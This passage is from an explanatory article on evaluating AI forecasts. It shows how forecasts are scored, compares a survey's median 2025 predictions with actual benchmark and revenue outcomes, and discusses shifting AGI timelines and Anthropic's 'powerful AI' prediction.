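Giving all seven answers equal probability would have scored 0.86, so the crowd did somewhat better than a blind guess. It gave the unnamed winner its second-largest share of probability, which kept its score down. A forecaster who had split all the probability between OpenAI (50%), Google (30%) and Anthropic (20%) would have scored 1.38.

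Nobody can score a forecast of the first AGI until AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues regard the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes as a basic weakness of the field. A tracker can build a record sooner by adding questions that settle within a year, such as which developer will have the highest ECI on a given date, or whether a developer missing from today's list will release a model within five points of the best. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions. For example, a tracker could ask how likely OpenAI is to lead at the end of 2027 if it completes another funding round, and how likely if it doesn't.

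A tracker's record on short-term questions shows whether events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but a good record doesn't guarantee good judgement about AGI.

### What past forecasts got wrong

The best recent evidence comes from a survey of 421 people who predicted how AI would develop in 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
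|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cyber-security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

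The forecasters predicted most benchmark results well, where they could extend a trend. Their worst errors were about real-world outcomes such as revenue, which many expected to double or triple but which grew about 4.8-fold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure for OpenAI, which made the error worse. A tracker should check the latest value before extending any trend.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings in several areas. The median probabilities were 60% for cyber-security, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. Yes-or-no forecasts are often scored by squaring only the error on "yes", so lower scores are better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The median forecasts score (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than answering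 50% each time, because the large error on the third question outweighs the smaller errors on the other two. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill.

People who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the year's events about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups can extend the same benchmark trends but disagree about what high scores will lead to. Predicting benchmark scores accurately is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's date for AGI is right.

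Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier for years. Sarma and colleagues report that the estimated time to AGI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to five by 2025. Forecasters who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. A long series of changes in the same direction therefore suggests that they were reacting too slowly, though it doesn't prove that today's dates are still too late.

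Companies' forecasts deserve the same treatment. In March 2025 Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes this forecast more precise and gives reasons to doubt it. The forecast covers most disciplines, including biology and engineering, so success in mathematics alone would not make it right. A tracker should decide what would count as success in each field before the deadline passes.
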